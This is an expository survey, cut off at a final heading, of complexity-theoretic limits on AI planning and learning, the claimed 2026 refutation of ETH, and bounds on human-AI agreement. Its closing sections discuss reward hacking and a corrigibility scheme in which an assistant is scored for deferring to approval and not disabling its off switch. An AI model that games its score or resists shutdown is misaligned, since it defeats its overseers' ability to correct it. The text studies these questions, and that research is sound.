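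In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that no method avoids this difficulty in general unless P = NP. A fast program that could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.49 could also be used to find a satisfying assignment. It would first estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the whole formula is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. If the estimate is lower, some satisfying assignment makes it false. Fixing the variable to that value and repeating the process for the others gives a satisfying assignment after 50 queries, if one exists. If none exists, a quick check of the result against the formula reveals this.

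Always answering 0.5 ignores the model and gives an error of at most 0.5, and it is NP-hard to guarantee a smaller error. Realizability is therefore not enough for a bounded agent, which may have a short, exactly correct model and still be unable to work out what it implies. Tree-shaped networks are an exception, because exact inference in them is fast.

Checking an existing plan is also hard in the worst case. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that evaluating a given plan in a compactly described world is PP-complete. PP includes problems of deciding whether most of an exponential number of cases meet some condition. The hard cases are those in which the plan's success rate is extremely close to the threshold. If an estimate within 0.01 of the success rate is enough, simulating the plan 18,500 times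 can provide it.

### Learnable from little data, but not quickly

With 2¹⁰⁰ options, Hedge needs a moderate amount of data but far too much computation. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning problem for which a moderate amount of data is enough, but no algorithm can avoid the excessive computation unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized program can solve in polynomial time with no false "yes" answers and a limited chance of missing a "yes".

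Kane and colleagues studied a learning problem in which the value of the best policy from any state is a weighted sum of d known features. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples a learner needs is polynomial in d, however many states there are. They proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time learner can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of the best total reward, even if there are only two actions and the current state and action fully determine the next state.

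The proof starts from a formula with at most one satisfying assignment. Each state assigns true or false to each variable. The agent sees a clause that is false under the current assignment and chooses one of its three variables to flip. The solution makes that clause true, so it differs from the current assignment in at least one of those variables, and flipping that variable brings the agent closer to the solution. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. If the agent runs out of time, its chance of a reward is so small that a polynomial-time learner would almost never see one. A learner that finds a good policy therefore finds the solution.

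The translation is much less efficient than the one for planning. A learner that took d² steps would give a method for formulas with v variables that takes about v⁸⁰ steps. For 100 variables that is 10¹⁶⁰ steps, far more than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, and the method is faster only above roughly 770 variables. The theorem therefore rules out a polynomial-time learner in general but gives little reason to expect learning to be hard on small problems. Stronger bounds in the same paper and in Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assumed a randomized form of ETH and lost their support when ETH was refuted.

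### Special cases with faster algorithms

Sparse sampling, a method by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, makes the cost of planning independent of the number of states. The agent needs a simulator of the world. From its current state, it simulates each action several times, does the same from every state it reaches, and continues to a fixed depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each point. The number of simulated steps is about

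(actions × samples per action)^horizon

With 2 actions, 10 samples and 5 steps, the planner makes 3.2 million simulator calls, which take a few milliseconds at a billion per second. With 10 actions, 100 samples and 10 steps, it makes 10³⁰ calls, which would take about 32 trillion years at the same rate. A planner that has only a simulator can't avoid exponential growth in the number of calls as the number of steps increases. If two actions per step lead to 2⁵⁰ different endpoints after 50 steps, and only one endpoint has a reward, the planner has to search about half of them on average.

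For POMDPs, informative sensors can make planning easier. Let p and q be two beliefs about the state, and let Kp and Kq be the distributions of observations they predict. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, require that

‖Kp − Kq‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖p − q‖₁

for all p and q, where γ is a constant above zero and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. For example, a sensor that correctly identifies which of two states the world is in 80% of the time has γ = 0.6. Old observations then soon become irrelevant, and the agent can plan almost optimally using only a short recent history. This takes quasi-polynomial time. A matching lower bound assumed ETH, so a polynomial-time algorithm is possible again.

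Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if somebody who sees only the current observation can guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that 20 consecutive guesses are all wrong is about one in a million. The agent doesn't know which guesses were right, so their algorithm tracks how long ago the last right guess probably was. Computing the best γ is NP-hard, but a program can compute the best ρ in polynomial time, so a user can check whether this guarantee applies to a given model.

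The running time is still very long. Suppose there are 10 states, 10 actions and 10 observations, with ρ = 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.1. If all the unspecified constants are 1, the new algorithm's bound is about 10⁴⁶ steps for a horizon of 10, whereas trying all histories takes about 10¹⁸. For a horizon of 100, the bound is 10⁸³, far below the 10¹⁹⁸ histories, but neither computation is feasible.

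### Games without a deadline

In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token along the arrows of a graph forever. Each arrow has a number, and one player wants a low long-run average while the other wants a high one. As Dorfman and Zwick (2026) explain in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the token's position, and finding the best reply to a fixed strategy is easy. Short evidence therefore exists for both "yes" and "no" answers to whether one player can keep the average below a given threshold, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding which answer is correct.

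In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (Zwick, 2026) gave the fastest randomized algorithm then known, which was subexponential. In October, OpenAI released quasi-polynomial algorithms in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) for mean-payoff games, the related parity games, and stochastic games, where chance sometimes moves the token.

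In the same month, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached a similar result by a more general route. The values of a game's positions satisfy an equation v = f(v), where applying f to any two guesses multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − γ. Applying f repeatedly finds the values, but if γ is 2⁻⁵⁰, this can take more than 10¹⁵ rounds. The paper's algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the right values. In each round, it finds a side for every position that it can move inwards without excluding those values, which shrinks the box to 7/8 of its width. About 104 rounds reduce the width to a millionth of its original size. To find these sides, the algorithm solves problems with half as many positions and combines many weak answers by majority vote.

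For d positions and an error of ε, the total time is at most

(log(1/(γε)))^(C·log² d)

for some constant C. With 1,000 positions, γ = 2⁻⁵⁰, ε = 10⁻⁶, natural logarithms and C = 1, this is about 10⁸⁰, compared with roughly 10¹⁶ applications of f by simple repetition. The advantage appears only when γ is very much smaller, as it can be in large games.

Dorfman and Zwick also proved that, even when the value of every position in a mean-payoff game is known, finding a strategy that achieves those values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. It is just as hard for a player who has been given an optimal strategy for the opponent, because the best reply to one optimal strategy can fail against another.

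### Applying worst-case results to a particular agent

An agent that stacks blocks doesn't have to solve every problem its planning language can describe. Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, but finding one at most twice as long is easy. The agent leaves alone any block that is already in its final place with everything below it correct. It puts the others on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. This moves each of those blocks at most twice, and every plan has to move each of them at least once.

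Hard inputs may also be too rare to matter, or small changes may make them easy. Bylander found that most planning problems drawn from certain distributions are easy. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives methods that solve mean-payoff games without chance moves in polynomial time on average after small random changes to the costs. This result may apply to an agent whose costs come from noisy measurements, but it may not apply when an opponent sets the costs exactly.

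These limits apply to any solver, so they do not imply that machines plan worse than people. Bylander argues that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so intelligence must consist of something else. A system can therefore be a highly capable planner, and a dangerous one, without solving any of these problems in general.

If the usual conjectures hold, the results rule out a guarantee of finding the best plan for every describable problem in a reasonable time. A designer can offer a weaker guarantee by letting the agent stop without an answer. When nothing happens at random, the agent can test a plan by simulating it once, so it can guarantee that every plan it carries out will reach the goal in its model. This protects the agent from disaster only if the model is right and the agent has something safe to do when it finds no plan in time.

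## Hardness results that rest on unproved assumptions

A proof that a planning problem is NP-hard doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm has to be. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but one that takes n^(log n) steps still might. Pilipczuk's *ETH&SETH* gives the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits each of its n points exactly once. Trying every order takes about n! steps. For a long time the best known method took about 2ⁿ, and an algorithm from 2010 takes about 1.657ⁿ. Assuming P ≠ NP isn't enough to determine how far such improvements can go.

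Nobody has yet proved that any problem in NP needs logic circuits that grow faster than linearly with input size, as Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. Theorists therefore assume that one well-studied problem takes at least a certain amount of time and work out what follows for other problems.

### How a conditional lower bound works

The usual starting point is 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each clause joins at most three variables or negated variables. Let s be the number of variables plus the number of clauses. Suppose a fast reduction turns any such formula into a route-planning problem with N = s² locations. The argument then goes as follows:

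1. Assume that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cs) steps for some constant c above zero.
2. Suppose that some algorithm plans routes in 2^(N^0.4) steps.
3. Translating a formula and running this algorithm would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.8) steps.
4. For large s, that is far fewer than 2^(cs), which contradicts the assumption.

If the assumption is true, no such route planner exists. If it is false, the argument proves nothing, though route planning may still be just as hard. A shorter translation would have given a stronger result, since translating to s locations instead of s² would also have ruled out much slower planners.

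The table lists the main assumptions about satisfiability, where n is the number of variables. Each assumption implies the ones below it.

| Assumption | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ETH | For every ε > 0, there is a clause length k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps | False |
| ETH | 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0 | False |
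| SH | No algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0 | Open |
| P ≠ NP | No algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time | Open |

Average-case and cryptographic assumptions don't fit into this order. One average-case assumption is that no efficient program can certify that random k-SAT formulas with many clauses are unsatisfiable, although nearly all of them are. One cryptographic assumption is that factoring the product of two large random primes is hard. Both imply P ≠ NP, but nobody has derived them from P ≠ NP or from SH. They are more informative about an agent that faces typical inputs.

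Even a strong assumption of this kind can give a weak result. A rule in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is a list of alternatives, each requiring several conditions at once. According to *On Learning vs. Refutation*, one well-known argument from the strongest plausible conjecture about random k-SAT gives only a quasi-polynomial lower bound on the time needed to learn DNF rules. The best known algorithm takes roughly exp(n^(1/3)) steps, which grows much faster than that bound.

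### The refutation of ETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999, and hundreds of lower bounds came to depend on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm for formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length:

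(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

Here O(…) means "at most a constant times". The exponent divided by n tends to zero, so for every constant c above zero, the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. This refutes ETH and therefore strong ETH. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

An internal Claude model had found an algorithm of the same kind on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies' results come with proofs written for the proof checker Lean. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

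*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with an example of three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the settings that obey each rule separately and multiply the counts.

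The algorithm separates the rules gradually. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, where "on" is 1 and "off" is 0. Each rule gives every setting a score, which is 1 or 0 when T = 0. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight settings and adding the products gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the total is the product of two small counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The line's slope is −2, so going back to T = 0 adds 2 and gives the correct count of 5.

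For a large formula, the line becomes a curve of higher degree. The algorithm computes points and rates of change on this curve at several values of T where the formula nearly splits into small groups. It then reconstructs the count from these points and rates. Smaller groups are quicker to count but leave more connections between groups to track. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

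### Why nobody can use the algorithm

If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and falls to n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables. With natural logarithms, which OpenAI's paper uses, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million variables and would fall to n/2 at about 10³². These figures illustrate how slowly the exponent falls, but they don't predict running times, because the paper doesn't give the constant.

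Dias and Lima calculated that, with natural logarithms and a constant of 3, the bound falls below the 2ⁿ steps of trying every assignment only above 10¹²⁶ variables. With a constant of 10, this happens only above 10³⁵¹⁷ variables. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's best proof and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, it guarantees no improvement on 2ⁿ until the number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write.

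In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the algorithm's settings instead of the bound. The version with the best bound uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 decimal digits. The version in the main part of the paper uses exhaustive search below 2^(10¹⁰) variables, so both versions use exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

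Later algorithms may be faster, since the first published version of a method is seldom the fastest. Dias and Lima prove that the version in the example above takes at least 2^(c√n) steps on certain random formulas, for some constant c > 0. Their result doesn't apply to OpenAI's other versions.

ETH never set a minimum running time for inputs of a particular size. An algorithm that took 2^(n/1,000,000) steps would have been consistent with it, and could have solved formulas with 10 million variables in about a thousand steps, plus the time to read them. The refutation changes almost nothing about which problems an agent with a deadline can solve, though it does change which lower bounds a designer or an overseer can still cite.

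### Which other problems become easier

The new algorithm also applies to problems with a short enough translation into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover, Independent Set and k-Set Cover as examples.

Other problems gain nothing because their translations are too long. Suppose a company wants to choose some of n sites for radio masts so that the masts form a connected network. The natural way to express "connected" is to give each mast a parent mast that links it to the rest. Naming one of n possible parents takes about log₂ n true-or-false variables, so the formula has about n log₂ n variables. With a million sites, that is about 20 million variables, and the exponent is about 19n even if the hidden constant is 1, so trying all 2ⁿ sets of sites would be much faster.

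The same obstacle applies to the travelling salesman problem, for which the best known algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, and to Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. A separate algorithm in the *OpenAI Math Collection* solves Subset Sum in 2^(0.49n) steps, which improves slightly on the earlier 2^(n/2). According to *Computational Complexity*, subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The new Subset Sum algorithm is much slower than that.

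A lower bound may also be true even if the assumption used to prove it is false. Under ETH, finding k mutual friends among n people takes time n to a power proportional to k, so trying every group is close to the best possible. Chukhin points out that the reduction behind this result would turn a much faster search into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, but a fast algorithm for 3-SAT isn't known to give a much faster search. Chukhin also proves a bound of the same form without any assumption, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers and for groups that are not too large compared with n.

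### An older hypothesis takes over

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, writing as the MIT Hardness Group, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. SH originally stated that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of a formula of total length L, with clauses of any size, in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero. After the refutation, several researchers independently suggested a "Weak ETH", which is the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables n in place of L.

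Brunner and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses are equivalent. The difficult step is that a formula can have many more clauses than variables, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the formula's size may be slow relative to n. They use sparsification, which splits a formula into many formulas with the same variables but fewer clauses. Suppose somebody could solve 3-SAT in 2^((n+m)^0.9) steps. If a constant in the method is 1, one can split any formula into about 2^(n^0.95) formulas with about n^1.05 clauses each. Solving them all takes about

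2^(n^0.95 + n^0.945)

steps, since 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. For large n this is less than 2^(n^0.96), which contradicts Weak ETH.

Most reductions then work as before. If a translation turns formulas of size s into problems of size N = s^b, SH rules out algorithms that take 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps. In the route-planning argument, for example, the resulting algorithm for 3-SAT takes 2^(s^0.8) steps, which contradicts SH as well as ETH. The table gives three of the examples Brunner and colleagues list, omitting polynomial factors. In it, o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n.

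| Problem | Size after translation | Running time ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of n points with three colours | s | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in the plane | s² | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | s/log s | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The loss in the first two rows is small. For example, with ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 933.

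### Bounds that depend on a logarithm

The bound in the third row of the table weakens more. The task in k × k Clique is to choose one point from each of k rows of k points so that every two chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes k^k = 2^(k log₂ k) steps, and under ETH no algorithm could be much faster. An algorithm that took 2^k steps would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s/log s) steps. This doesn't contradict SH, because s/log s eventually exceeds s^(1−ε) for every ε above zero. With 100 rows of points, trying every choice takes 10²⁰⁰ steps, while a 2^k algorithm would take about 10³⁰. Szeider has proposed treating the ETH bound for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

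Quasi-polynomial lower bounds usually need translations that make the problem much larger, and whether the bounds still hold under SH depends on exactly how much larger. Suppose a formula of size s becomes a problem of size N = 2^(√s). ETH then ruled out algorithms that take N^(o(log N)) steps, because these would solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(s)) steps. Under SH, the same translation rules out algorithms that take N^((log N)^(1−ε)) steps. This bound is slightly weaker but still larger than any polynomial.

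If instead N = 2^(s/log s), SH does not imply the lower bound. A planner that took N³ steps would solve 3-SAT in 2^(3s/log s) steps, which is fast enough to contradict ETH but not SH. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are slower than this, so they don't provide such a planner, and the lower bound is neither proved nor refuted.

Xiaoyu Li's paper *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?* (2026) proposes assumptions that can fill this gap. As Brunner and colleagues describe them, each states that no randomized algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in

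2^(L/(log L)^c)

steps, for some chosen c above zero. The new algorithms show that this is false if c is below 1/2, and it remains open for larger values. With c = 0.6, Li's assumption would rule out the N³ planner, and every other polynomial-time planner for that problem. But it would take only a modest improvement on the algorithms of October 2026 to refute it.

### Agent results that assumed ETH

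Several results about agents used ETH or its randomized form, which also covers algorithms that make random choices. The randomized form is false too, because a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomized one.

The planning results are the easiest to repair. Bylander's translation of satisfiability into planning produces at most twice as many conditions as the formula has variables and clauses combined. SH therefore implies that no algorithm solves all planning problems of this kind with N conditions in 2^(N^0.99) steps. Bäckström and Jonsson used ETH in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* to prove that many families of planning problems take exponential time. Wherever the translation from 3-SAT is similarly short, replacing ETH with SH weakens their bounds from 2^(cN) to 2^(N^(1−ε)).

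How much of the lower bound for observable POMDPs still holds under SH depends on the size of the problems its translation produces. If their size is about 2^(√s), SH implies a slightly weaker quasi-polynomial bound. If it is nearly 2^s, the bound requires a new proof or an assumption like Li's.

Kane and colleagues' main result on reinforcement learning with linear features does not depend on ETH, but their stronger bounds need a new assumption. Brunner and colleagues extend SH to randomized algorithms, but their theorem covers only deterministic translations from ordinary 3-SAT, followed by a single run of the algorithm. Kane and colleagues start from formulas with at most one satisfying assignment, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Someone would have to show that SH makes these formulas hard too, and then track the size of the learning problem.

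The bounds for learning decision trees have weaker support. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) proves under randomized ETH that no polynomial-time program can always find a small tree that approximates a given function. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) gives the corresponding limit for learning from random examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution. It rules out running times of about n^(log log s), where n is the number of input variables and s is now the tree's size. For a tree of size 1,000, that is only about n^3.3. A translation short enough for SH would have given a much larger bound under ETH, so the proof probably uses a longer one, in which case SH does not support the bound.

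Older hardness results about decision trees assume only that P ≠ NP. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* cites proofs that it is NP-hard to find the smallest tree equivalent to a given one, or even to approximate its size. If P ≠ NP, neither task can be done in polynomial time, but the proofs don't establish how much longer the tasks take.

*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (July 2026) gives a learning result that assumes randomized ETH, which was disproved three months later. Under that assumption, learning formulas built from "and" and "or" without "not", with n inputs and size n, takes n^(Ω(log n)) steps, an exponent at least proportional to log n. This holds even if the learner may answer with a much larger circuit of the same kind. Since the exponent contains log n rather than log log n, a slightly weaker version could follow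 from randomized SH, again depending on the length of the translation.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Hardness results that assumed the Unique Games Conjecture became stronger in the same month. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version, among the manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October.

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. For example, if the values are 0 to 9, a constraint might require y to equal x + 3 modulo 10. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints to the others. A connected game with ten values needs at most ten attempts.

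This method fails if even the best assignment violates a few constraints, because a single wrong link can make everything that follows from it wrong. Subhash Khot conjectured that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies, for example, 99% of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%. OpenAI's proof gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT that produces this gap, and does the same for any other pair of percentages above and below one half.

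Every hardness result that assumed the conjecture now requires only P ≠ NP. One of them concerns Vertex Cover. Suppose an agent has to place cameras at the junctions of a network of corridors so that every corridor has a camera on at least one end. If the agent repeatedly picks a corridor without a camera and puts one at each end, it uses at most twice the minimum number, because any solution needs a camera at one of those two junctions. The OpenAI Math Collection also contains a direct proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99, is NP-hard.

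## Lower bounds on agreeing about objectives, and a guarantee for corrigibility

Lower bounds on communication set a minimum number of bits that people or machines must exchange to complete a task, however fast they compute. Many have been proved without assuming conjectures such as P ≠ NP. These bounds matter for an agent that must learn from people what they want before it acts.

### Agreeing to disagree

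In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two honest Bayesians with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for some event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then the two probabilities are equal, even if they rest on different evidence.

Talking can bring them to this point. Suppose x and y are the results of two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and Alice and Bob want to estimate (2x + y)/3. Alice sees that x = 1 and announces 0.83. Bob sees that y = 0, infers x from Alice's announcement, and announces 0.67. Alice can now infer y, so they agree.

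Aumann's theorem doesn't limit the length of such a conversation. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that it can be short. If two agents take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their shared prior. The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate. As long as the listener's new estimate differs from the speaker's by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so this can't continue for more than 1/(δε²) messages.

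For example, two such people who discuss the chance that seas will rise by 30 cm need at most 64 messages to agree within 0.25 with probability 0.75, however much each of them knows. Two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low" also work, but the bound then has a larger constant. Aaronson's best lower bound for all protocols is only on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

### What bounded agents have to compute

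If each agent's knowledge takes n bits, an exact estimate may require averaging over 2ⁿ possible states. Aaronson gives bounded agents two subroutines, one that evaluates the quantity in a given state and one that samples a state that fits what either agent initially knows. To interpret a message, an agent samples what the other might know and works out what the other would then have said. What the other would have said depends on earlier messages, so the samples branch into a tree. The agents also add random noise to their messages, because otherwise a tiny sampling error could change a message from "medium" to "high".

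The agents could agree trivially by ignoring their evidence and both answering 1/3, so Aaronson also requires that an unbounded referee who reads the conversation and knows everything the agents know can barely distinguish them from perfect Bayesians. The number of subroutine calls doesn't depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals 262,144 when ε = δ = 0.25.

The subroutines may also be slow. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) explains that Aaronson reduces agreement to sampling from correct posterior distributions, and that even approximate inference is NP-hard for large Bayesian networks.

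### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this model to N agents, including people, and M objectives. Each objective gives every one of D possible states a score between 0 and 1. The states might be conversations with a chatbot, for example, and the objectives honesty and privacy. The agents may start from different priors. They reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

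Pr(|i's expected score − k's expected score| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

In the table, ν is the distance between two agents' priors, and the bounds omit constants.

| Agents and method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any agents, any method | At least M·N²·log(1/ε) bits in the worst case |
| Agents who change their beliefs gradually and first build a common prior | At least M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case |
| Unbounded agents, Nayebi's algorithm | At most M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
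| Bounded agents, sampling | At most a time exponential in N²·D and in M²·N⁷/(ε²δ²) |

The factor M appears because the agents settle each objective separately. There are about N²/2 pairs of agents, and log(1/ε) is the number of binary digits in an estimate of the required precision. The term with D comes from converting the agents' different priors into a common one. The agents then hold Aaronson's conversation, dividing the allowed failure probability δ among all objectives and pairs.

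Suppose ten agents have to agree on five objectives with 1,000 states each, to within ε = 0.01 and with δ = 0.05. If the constants are 1, the general lower bound is about 3,300 bits, and the algorithm's bound is 5 × 10¹⁵ messages. Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matching up to polynomial terms, but here those terms amount to a factor of more than a trillion. Part of the gap is avoidable, because Nayebi's formula contains δ² where Aaronson's theorem for N agents has δ. With δ, the algorithm's bound would be about 5 × 10¹¹ messages.

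The factor N² doesn't apply to every group either. If agents share a prior and communicate through one central agent, Aaronson's bound grows only linearly in N for fixed ε and δ, so the worst cases must involve different priors or a very small δ.

Even very loose agreement is far from practical for bounded agents using this method. Two unbounded agents with a common prior need at most 8 messages to agree on one objective with ε = δ = 1/2. For bounded agents, Nayebi's formula gives about 10^36,864 subroutine calls if each step of the tree has 100 branches. If the agents must also be hard to distinguish from perfect Bayesians, the number of calls has about 19 trillion digits. These are upper bounds for one method, so they don't prove that agreement must take this long.

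### Learning all human values

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and calls this a "no free lunch" principle. But the general lower bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. With a million objectives instead of five, the ten agents would need at least 83 megabytes, which is easy to send. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, such as one for each of 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the theorem doesn't show that human values involve that many.

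The value of M also depends on how people divide those values into objectives. The agents could agree on one overall score, which would reduce M to 1, although that score might depend on more states. Objectives may also overlap. For example, someone who has learned what people consider private already knows something about what they consider harmful. The bound holds for the hardest objectives and priors, and actual human values may be much easier to agree on. A model trained on human writing may also have received many of the necessary bits before anyone gives it an objective. Those bits still count toward the lower bound, but supplying them takes little extra effort.

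Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment, because an agent could estimate people's values perfectly and not act on them. Agents can agree on a wrong estimate, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. Agreement doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. They may exchange arbitrarily many bits even in games with low communication complexity, and the guaranteed value of their choice falls exponentially as communication complexity rises.

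Nayebi argues that perfect Bayesians are the best case, so alignment can only be harder for real agents. This is convincing if real agents must meet the same standard, but a lower standard may be enough. A person and a robot can give various accidents different scores for how bad they would be and still choose the same way to avoid them. Nayebi's model can represent this by making the objective "is this the best action?", and a lower bound for agreement on every score then does not necessarily apply.

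### Rare states and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Nayebi concludes that it is "globally inevitable" for bounded agents in large state spaces. The supporting theorem uses two priors that differ by only ν = e^(−D). Any method based on Aaronson's sampling trees needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. For D = 100, that is about 3 × 10⁴³ samples.

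The theorem confirms that a finite sample misses sufficiently rare states. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so before the two agents see any evidence, their expected scores differ by less than 10⁻⁴³, and they already agree for any practical ε. A rare state becomes dangerous when an agent can steer towards it, and Nayebi's model contains no actions that would let it do so. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent will find and exploit errors in its score. It also leaves open whether people could find such a state by other means, such as reading the program that computes the score.

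Nayebi recommends testing agents mainly in situations where mistakes would do the most harm. This advice is sound even without the stronger conclusion, because uniform sampling rarely reaches those situations.

### Five terms in order of priority

Nayebi's other response is to choose a small set of objectives. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria for it in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, and not cause its own shutdown. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

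*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts with a one-round game. The assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either approve it or shut the assistant down. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five terms. The example weights in the table meet Nayebi's conditions if the caution term is always −1 or 0.

| Term | What it rewards | Values | Weight |
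|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 7 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| Caution | Keeping other goals achievable | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| Task | Doing the job well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Waiting earns at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, while acting without approval earns at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The assistant therefore always waits, whatever the task offers. The gaps between the other weights rule out lies and avoidable side effects in a similar way.

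The guarantee allows for small errors in learning and planning. If the learned total is within 0.01 of the right value in every possible situation, and the assistant's plan is within 0.01 of the best one, then with these weights the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or causes an avoidable side effect is at most about 12%.

The assistant needs a person's approval for every action, and the result can be no better than that person's decisions. In one of Nayebi's examples, the person approves everything, so a fully corrigible assistant carries out a harmful action every time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes the person shuts the assistant down whenever the proposed action has a lower expected value than shutdown.

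### Guarantees over many rounds

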